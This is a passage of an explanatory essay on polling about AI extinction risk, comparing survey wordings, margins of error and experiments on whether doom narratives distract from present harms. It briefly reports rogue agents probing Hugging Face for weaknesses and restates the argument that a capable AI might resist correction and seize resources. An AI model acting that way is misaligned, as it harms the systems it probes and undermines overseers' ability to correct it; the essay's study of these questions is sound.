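YouGov's respondents expected little progress in ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the Future of Life Institute survey who thought that AI able to do all four jobs would exist within two years. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such AI, which must have made it sound closer. YouGov's respondents were given two long and nearly identical lists, and some may have repeated their answers to finish sooner.

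Some respondents may also have been saying what they want AI to do. In both lists, 36% thought AI much worse than people at complex ethical decisions, the largest such share for any task. If some of them meant that a machine shouldn't make such decisions, ten years of technical progress wouldn't change their answer. Either way, many people who agree that AI will become more intelligent than humans don't seem to picture a machine that can do a chief executive's job, so their agreement is weak evidence that they expect AGI in the sense its developers intend.

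### The warnings of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, the press began linking the danger from advanced AI to particular systems. Many of the reports concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In mid-September, for instance, outlets reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the AI platform Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Warnings were now coming from people whose companies were building the technology. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI.

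On September 13–15, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%. Of the questions put to Americans that month, this one comes closest to measuring acceptance of AGI risk, because it asks people to judge the danger rather than say how they feel about it. However, "moderate" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another. Counting only the two stronger answers, 37% saw a serious risk.

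The 17% figure is also somewhat doubtful. If that many Americans were really almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, it ought to show in how they vote, save or plan for their children. Some respondents in online polls pick extreme answers without reading carefully, and others pick them to express strong worry.

Like YouGov, Public First found a political difference, though a smaller one. It found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump, even though he plays down the danger.

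In Politico's poll, about half also thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. People can think these leaders are sincere without trusting them. Later that month, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person who thinks Altman is sincere about the danger may well ask why OpenAI keeps building more powerful models.

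CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and preferred slowing development to stopping it.

The highest figure came from the Quinnipiac University Poll on September 30, in which 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording is milder than YouGov's, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival might not end the human race, and the threat could come from people who use AI to build weapons.

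Quinnipiac also separated misuse from loss of control, which few pollsters do. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The result doesn't quite support that, because respondents said which concern was greater, not by how much, and even those very worried about both had to choose. In the CBS poll, which didn't require a choice, most people were worried about models acting on their own.

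Still, a notable 33% of Americans were more concerned about AI itself than about the familiar danger of bad people using it.

In Britain, YouGov asked on September 10 whether the possibility of AI ending all human life was realistic or unrealistic. This question measures acceptance of the risk better than a question about concern does, because respondents can't answer that they are merely uneasy. YouGov later published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, after a week of warnings about the technology. The trend in its headline is like the one among American liberals.

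### Did the summer change people's minds?

The incidents and warnings may have contributed to the high figures in September, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did.

Few earlier polls asked the same questions, so it is hard to measure whether the summer changed opinion. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the result barely moved, which is no evidence of a general surge in alarm. The summer might still have raised fears for humanity without affecting views of everyday AI, since a rogue agent at a technology company has little to do with homework or customer service.

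Opinion was also shifting before the summer. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose eight points between March 2025 and spring 2026. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described Americans as "increasingly turning against artificial intelligence" and linked their fears to jobs and education. If concern was rising anyway, some of the September figures would have been high without any incidents.

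Liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents, but in the YouGov series concern rose only among liberals. Perhaps the two groups followed different news, or conservatives heard the president play down the danger. In that case, the incidents affected concern only through how people's preferred politicians and media presented them. Alternatively, liberals' concern may reflect a growing dislike of AI companies and the administration that supports them, and might have risen even without the incidents.

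Polling from 2023 and 2024 does not suggest that public warnings reliably produce lasting concern. YouGov found 46% concerned on April 3, 2023, within weeks of the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In May, the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. But concern had slipped to 43% by November, and by the end of 2024 it was ten points below the April figure. Either the April figure reflected a brief reaction to the letter, or the warnings had little effect and something else caused the changes.

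Pollsters also ask about extinction when it is in the news, so they tend to measure opinion when people have just been thinking about it. We can learn a lot about opinion in September from several AI polls taken within three weeks that month, but very little about whether the concern would last until Christmas.

Researchers would get better evidence by surveying the same people before and after an incident and comparing those who heard about it with those who didn't. Suppose concern rose by 12 points among people who had heard about the Hugging Face incident and by 9 points among people who hadn't. The incident's apparent effect would be 3 points, and the other 9 would need a different explanation. Even this comparison could mislead, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't. Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing at random who reads about an incident, but reading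 one article for a survey is very different from seeing headlines all summer.

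## Why do polls on the same danger disagree so widely?

In April 2023, 46% of American adults told YouGov (2023) they were concerned that AI would end the human race. That same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and found that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity. People can therefore accurately quote the 4% to argue that the public dismisses the danger, or the 53% to argue the opposite.

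The table compares six ways of asking about the danger. Quotation marks show the pollster's exact words.

| Type of question | Wording | Pollster, date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of concern | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov, April 3, 2023; 20,810 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood, no time limit | How likely the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" is to come true | Yahoo/YouGov, October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 US adults | 53% very or somewhat likely |
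| Likelihood within a period | How likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and in the next 50 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023; 2,444 US adults | 9% (10 years) and 22% (50 years) at least moderately likely |
| Most likely cause | Which of several threats is "most likely to cause human extinction" | Rethink Priorities, April 2023; 2,444 US adults | 4% chose AI |
| Up to three causes | Which threats are "the most likely to cause human extinction" | YouGov, August 14–16, 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | 16% chose robots or AI |
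| Open-ended naming | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | Rethink Priorities, July 31–August 2, 2024; 1,452 British adults | 9% named AI |

### From 46% to 4% in one month

Public opinion can't have changed that much within April 2023, and the samples were far too large for chance to explain the gap. A second YouGov poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11, helps to separate the causes because it asked about both concern and likelihood. It again found 46% concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. So asking about likelihood instead of concern lowered the figure by only two points.

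Adding a deadline made much more difference. YouGov's questions about AI had none, so respondents could have been thinking of any point in the future. Rethink Priorities found that 22% of respondents considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, but only 9% did for the next ten years. The same people answered both questions, so the drop comes from the deadline alone.

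Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction each decade. Over 50 years, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That person might reasonably call extinction "slightly likely" within ten years and "moderately likely" within 50.

YouGov's respondents gave low answers when a question had a deadline. Only 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade from any cause. That group should include anyone who expected AI to end it by then, so at most 18% should hold that belief, which is consistent with the 9% from Rethink Priorities.

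Some of the difference between YouGov's 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22% probably comes from the answer options and the samples. Respondents who saw a small but real danger could tell Rethink Priorities that extinction was "slightly likely", which didn't count towards the 22%, whereas YouGov's 44% included everyone who chose "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and dropped people who failed attention checks. It used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, and projected the results onto the US population. A different weighting method that accounted for how often people use the internet gave nearly the same results.

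The 4% is the share of people who ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, so it doesn't measure how likely people thought extinction from AI was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war and 25% from AI will choose nuclear war, and so will someone who thinks AI is harmless. Of those polled, 42% chose nuclear war. Since 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 4% ranked AI first, at least four in five of that 22% must have thought something else was a more likely cause.

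### What "concerned" measures

Rethink Priorities objects that YouGov's concern question does not separate how probable respondents think extinction is from how terrible they think it would be or how anxious they feel about it. Carol, the invented payroll clerk who gives AI a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, could truthfully say she was very concerned, because that is a high chance when everyone might die.

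Rethink Priorities asked about probability and daily worry in separate questions. It found that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The question covered every negative effect on their lives and on society, so active anxiety about extinction must have been even less common.

YouGov's second poll also supports the objection. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When asked about particular causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but not about it ending in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario more probable than the broader category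 it belongs to.

People's concern about a danger can also differ from how likely they think it is. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two percentages nearly match, but the people who are concerned may not all be the same people who think it likely. Some may be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, while others may be resigned to one they expect.

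The concern question is more useful for measuring change. If it overstates acceptance of the risk by about the same amount each time, the error largely cancels when we compare years. Extinction would have been just as bad in 2023 as in 2026, so a rise in concern has to come from something else, such as a higher estimate of the danger or more attention to it. YouGov has repeated the question since 2023, so it is a better guide to the trend than a more precise question asked once. But the answers don't show whether people have raised their estimate or have just seen a frightening headline.

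### Lists and blank spaces

People name AI less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they see it on a list. Rethink Priorities gave British adults three blank spaces for likely causes of extinction, and 9% wrote down AI or robots. When YouGov offered Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI.

This difference is more striking because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. We would therefore expect higher percentages in the open-ended survey. That happened with climate change, which 58% wrote down and 38% chose from the list, but a smaller share of people wrote down AI than chose it from the list.

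Perhaps people don't think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible, or perhaps they do think of it but are afraid of looking silly. Rethink Priorities looked for signs of such embarrassment in its American poll by asking people to guess how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held that view themselves. The gap may mean that a few people hid their real opinion, or that people are bad at guessing what others think.

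Answers to list questions do change with events. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

In the United States, we can compare how threats fare when respondents rate each one separately and when they have to choose:

| Threat | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among up to three, August 2025 |
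|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| An asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Timing explains little of the fall for AI. The two polls were more than two years apart, but 43% were still concerned about AI in June 2025. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, but almost none seem to have considered it a leading threat. AI kept about a third of its share when people could choose at most three threats, far more than alien invasion but less than any of the others in the table. The limit wasn't the only reason for the fall, because YouGov's respondents chose about two threats on average, so many could have added AI but didn't.

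A limit on answers can also change which party looks more worried. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for anything else. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and were less likely than Labour or Liberal Democrat voters to name climate change. When YouGov asked about concern in September 2026, with no limit on how many things people could worry about, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI.

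### Agreeing with everything

Agreement bias is the tendency to accept whatever statement a pollster presents. The Yahoo/YouGov survey shows how much it may matter. Respondents rated five predictions about AI, and a majority called every one of them likely:

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 63% |
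| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too advanced to control. Both could be true, since people might lose control of a machine no smarter than they are, but they are an odd combination. Respondents may also have used "somewhat likely" to mean about one chance in three. If so, they could consistently call incompatible predictions somewhat likely, but the 53% would then include many people who don't expect AI to destroy humanity.

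In the same survey, 47% of respondents expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 6% therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

Part of the explanation may be that the five predictions had no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to choose a side or skip the question. When asked about AI's overall effect, 13% chose "not sure". If the same share had been undecided about AI destroying humanity, and their forced answers had split evenly, the 53% would fall to about 47%.

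Milder wording raises agreement. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report, says 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in an August YouGov survey of registered voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That April, YouGov had found only 46% of adults concerned about AI ending the human race. A person can agree that something "could someday" happen just by thinking it possible. Quinnipiac University Poll's 73% in September 2026 also came from a question about what AI "could potentially" do. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much smaller share, 27% of registered voters in early summer 2026, when a pollster asked whether extinction was likely.

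The answer scale matters too. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The options were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned. Without a "not very concerned" option, people with only slight concern may have picked "somewhat", which 28% chose. However, 41% were extremely or very concerned, so the missing option can't explain the whole result. "Dominating" is also a less drastic outcome than ending the human race, and some people may already see signs of it in their jobs.

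People can agree with statements on both sides of an issue without being biased. YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. For instance, 83% agreed with a statement, adapted from Pope Leo XIV, that AI can't know what love or friendship means, and 61% agreed with another of his, that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationships. A person can consistently believe both, as the Pope does.

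### Definitions, question order and sponsors

A few words of explanation can change what respondents imagine. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April, 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people picture hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities also offered more gradations of good and harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The extra options left fewer people in the middle, with 19% expecting equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. The shares expecting more harm were much closer, at 31% for Rethink Priorities and 41% for Monmouth.

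Question order seems to have mattered less, at least in April 2023. In YouGov's first poll, the extinction question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suggested this had primed people, so YouGov moved the earlier question to the end in its second poll. It also asked about eight other causes of extinction and let people say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, but YouGov made all these changes at once, so some may have raised concern while others lowered it.

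YouGov did run a proper experiment on the wording of a different question, about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- With no arguments for or against, 57% supported a pause.
- With a mention of the technology leaders who had called for one, 61% did.
- With that mention and the critics' reply, 60% did.

With about 330 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of five or six points. The first poll had used the version that mentions only the technology leaders and found 69% support. Days later, the second poll found eight points less support with identical wording, a larger gap than any between the versions. The open letter on pausing AI was fresh news during the first poll, and the second poll asked different questions around this one.

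Sponsors can influence results by choosing the questions, even if the interviewing is sound. The Future of Life Institute's Bryson Gillette survey, for example, mentioned "extreme" risks. YouGov's August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, used the mild wording "could someday". But a sponsor's sympathies don't always predict the result. Rethink Priorities published its surveys on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on preventing extinction from AI, and it reported some of the lowest figures.

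Headlines can add to the apparent disagreement by misdescribing what a poll measured. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers the September 2026 poll for Politico, which measured how large respondents thought the risk was, not whether they feared it. The Express Tribune was closer to the question when it wrote that most Americans "see risk".

### Was the rise in 2025 real?

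Sampling error is tiny compared with a 40-point gap between two questions. It matters much more when the same question gets slightly different results a few months apart. For example, YouGov (2025) reported that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

In March, YouGov surveyed 1,132 adult citizens, of whom 14% were very concerned and 23% somewhat concerned. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.9 points. For a weighted sample, a standard approximation multiplies that margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is one. YouGov gives *s* as 0.921, which makes the multiplier 1.36 and the margin 4.0 points, the figure YouGov published. The June poll of 1,112 people also had a margin of about 4 points.

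The six-point rise is just above the 5.7-point margin of error for the difference between the two polls. That margin is smaller than the 8 points you get by adding the polls' separate margins, because both polls are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. If opinion had stayed the same, two polls like these would still differ by six points or more about one time in 25.

Rounding makes the result less certain. If the unrounded figures were 37.4% and 42.6%, the rise would be 5.2 points, which is less than the margin. YouGov also compared many other answers between March and June, and with enough comparisons a few will exceed the margin by chance.

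Judging by the polls before and after, concern probably did rise between March and June, but we can't say whether by two points or ten. YouGov (2025) described the March result as little changed from December 2024, when 36% were concerned, so March wasn't unusually low. The 45% in spring 2026 suggests that June wasn't unusually high either.

### What AI researchers name first

The choice of question can make experts look unconcerned too. A team led from University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analyzed mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%.

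Karanam sorted the answers by hand and acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement. Several categories cover fears about advanced AI. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, accounted for another 4.0%, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Because some answers fell into more than one category, these four together make up at most about 10%, about the same as malicious use.

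Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey supports a narrower conclusion, that few AI researchers put extinction first. When AI researchers were asked for probabilities in 2023, their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. A researcher who gives that estimate has good reason to name misinformation or fraud as the main worry, since both are already happening, and could still regard that 5% chance as a very serious risk.

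## Does worry about present AI carry over to general AI or compete with it?

Some researchers who prioritize AI's present harms object to public talk of extinction because they think it distracts from those harms. If they are right, the two concerns compete. Experiments suggest that reading about extinction does not make individuals care much less about present harms. It is harder to test whether the concerns compete for newspaper space, research money or lawmakers' time. It is also unclear whether using today's AI makes people more willing to accept the risk from AGI.

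### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training the most powerful models, cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, four of that paper's authors rejected the letter's reasoning in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), writing that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, who called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of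 us don't have".

The charge is slightly unfair, since the letter did include questions about propaganda and lost jobs. But those questions were about what future machines might do, while Gebru and colleagues were writing about damage that companies had already done. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and also wanted laws that require companies to document their training data and make them responsible for what their products produce.

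In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises their two main complaints, which are that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to develop AI and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

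The editors also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This is close to the more sceptical view that claims about AGI are marketing, because a company that warns its product might one day end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Gebru and colleagues complained of "AI hype", and in May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

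People can think AGI is hype without thinking it has distracted anyone, and they can regret how much attention AGI gets while still thinking it is dangerous.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee's view that fears that AI threatens human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The article criticizes both sides and argues that the usual list of immediate harms also neglects people in poorer countries.

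### Replies to the argument

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

They doubt both. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products, and cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by web searches, held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published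 the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked.

The evidence from web searches is weaker than it looks, because interest in present harms could have grown after ChatGPT's release and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless.

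The philosopher Huw Price defends attention to extinction with a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. This is a strong reason to take the danger seriously, but attention to one real danger can still distract from another. Price responds to this distraction argument by proposing work on both together, since today's decisions about AI may limit later choices.

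### Present failures as early evidence

Others think that present harms and a future catastrophe have the same causes. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. Continuing to run and acquiring resources would help a machine reach almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal might resist correction. On this view, a chatbot that states falsehoods despite its makers' efforts is a mild example of the difficulty of specifying goals, and the rogue agents in the news in summer 2026 are a more serious warning.

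A sceptic can take the same mistakes as a sign that AGI is far off. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems will get better at doing what people intend as they become more capable. If they do, today's failures are weak evidence about AGI, but if more capable systems still misunderstand or ignore their instructions, the same failures could do far more damage.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that the social and political harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even without AGI. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) make a practical case for cooperation, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Anyone persuaded by these arguments would have reason to extend their worry about present AI to general AI.

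### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make readers care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

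One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any differences between the groups' answers would come from the content and not the writing.

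Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this "capability" question mixed several ideas, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

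The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
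| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
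| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, but only one of those six is statistically significant after adjustment. If anything, concern about extinction carried over to present harms.

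The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction argument predicts this drop, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference, so a small drop is possible among Study 3's participants, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely.

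The two studies' results differ by about half a point, more than sampling error would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Study 2 also had each person rate one randomly chosen immediate risk, while Study 3 had people rate them all. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

Throughout Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe for humanity would presumably be worse than biased software. Perhaps people gave lower impact ratings to harms they did not expect to happen.

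The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results, which show no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Where attention is scarcer

Participants in these experiments could rate every risk as high, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents. Editors with limited front-page space, foundations with fixed budgets and legislatures with full calendars have to make similar choices. If an editor drops a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction, readers may never learn about the software. Hoes and Gilardi's main test could not detect that kind of loss because it compared people who read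 extinction headlines with people who read none.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about institutions, including funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible.

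Opinion polls show little sign that the two worries compete. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who worried about one AI issue tended to worry about the others. According to YouGov, between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by six points, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among issues. But they do not show that one worry caused another, because a more negative view of AI in general could have raised all three.

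In Britain, heavy coverage of extinction risk from AI does not seem to have displaced everyday worries. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a poll from the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. When AI came up, 50% of Britons said they thought first of its effect on everyday life, including jobs, while 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival. Both figures were essentially the same as in an earlier poll.

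### Do people who use AI fear extinction more?

Hoes and Gilardi's paper gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines, so we can't tell from it whether reading about bias or deepfakes makes people more willing to accept a later catastrophe. Comparing AI users with non-users provides some indirect evidence about the effect of experience.

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

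Age is one possible explanation, since young adults used AI more and were more concerned about it. In the same poll, 60% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

A rough calculation suggests that age explains only part of the 26-point gap. Suppose people under 30 make up a fifth of adults and 60% of them were concerned. For the overall figure to be 46%, about 42% of older adults must have been concerned. YouGov found in 2025 that 50% of people under 30 used AI at least weekly and 76% used it at all, compared with 23% and 51% of older adults. If using AI had no effect of its own, about 49% of weekly users and 44% of non-users would be concerned. Finer age groups would widen that five-point gap, and AI use may have skewed even younger in 2023, but these adjustments probably wouldn't bring it to 26 points.

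Another possible explanation is selection, since the people who chose to use AI early may already have differed from everyone else. At the time, ChatGPT was less than five months old, and the letter calling for a pause had come out about two weeks earlier. Someone who followed technology news closely would have been more likely both to try the new tools and to hear the warnings.

People who never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, which supports this explanation. Using a chatbot is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about those causes, so frequent users probably differed from non-users in other ways. Young people were also much more concerned than old people about dangers as different as climate change and asteroids, though both groups were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons.

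### Knowledge, real and claimed

In late 2024, YouGov found that 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Among respondents outside that group, the share was about 34%, a gap of 15 points. But the group had only about 133 of the 1,110 respondents, and with weighting the margin of error for the gap is around 12 points. The difference is probably real, though it could be small.

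The difference is also based on self-reports. Concern rose with *tested* knowledge in the Bryson Gillette survey too, but self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to actual knowledge. Some of YouGov's self-described experts may therefore have been enthusiastic users with no unusual knowledge.

AI use and concern about extinction have not risen together. The share of Americans who used AI tools grew from 51% in March 2024 to 59% that December, yet concern was lower that December than in April 2023. By spring 2026 concern had returned to roughly its April 2023 level, although Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had kept growing. If using AI raised concern by anything close to 26 points, the growth in users should have raised the national figure well above its 2023 level, unless something else lowered it.

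### Frequent users today

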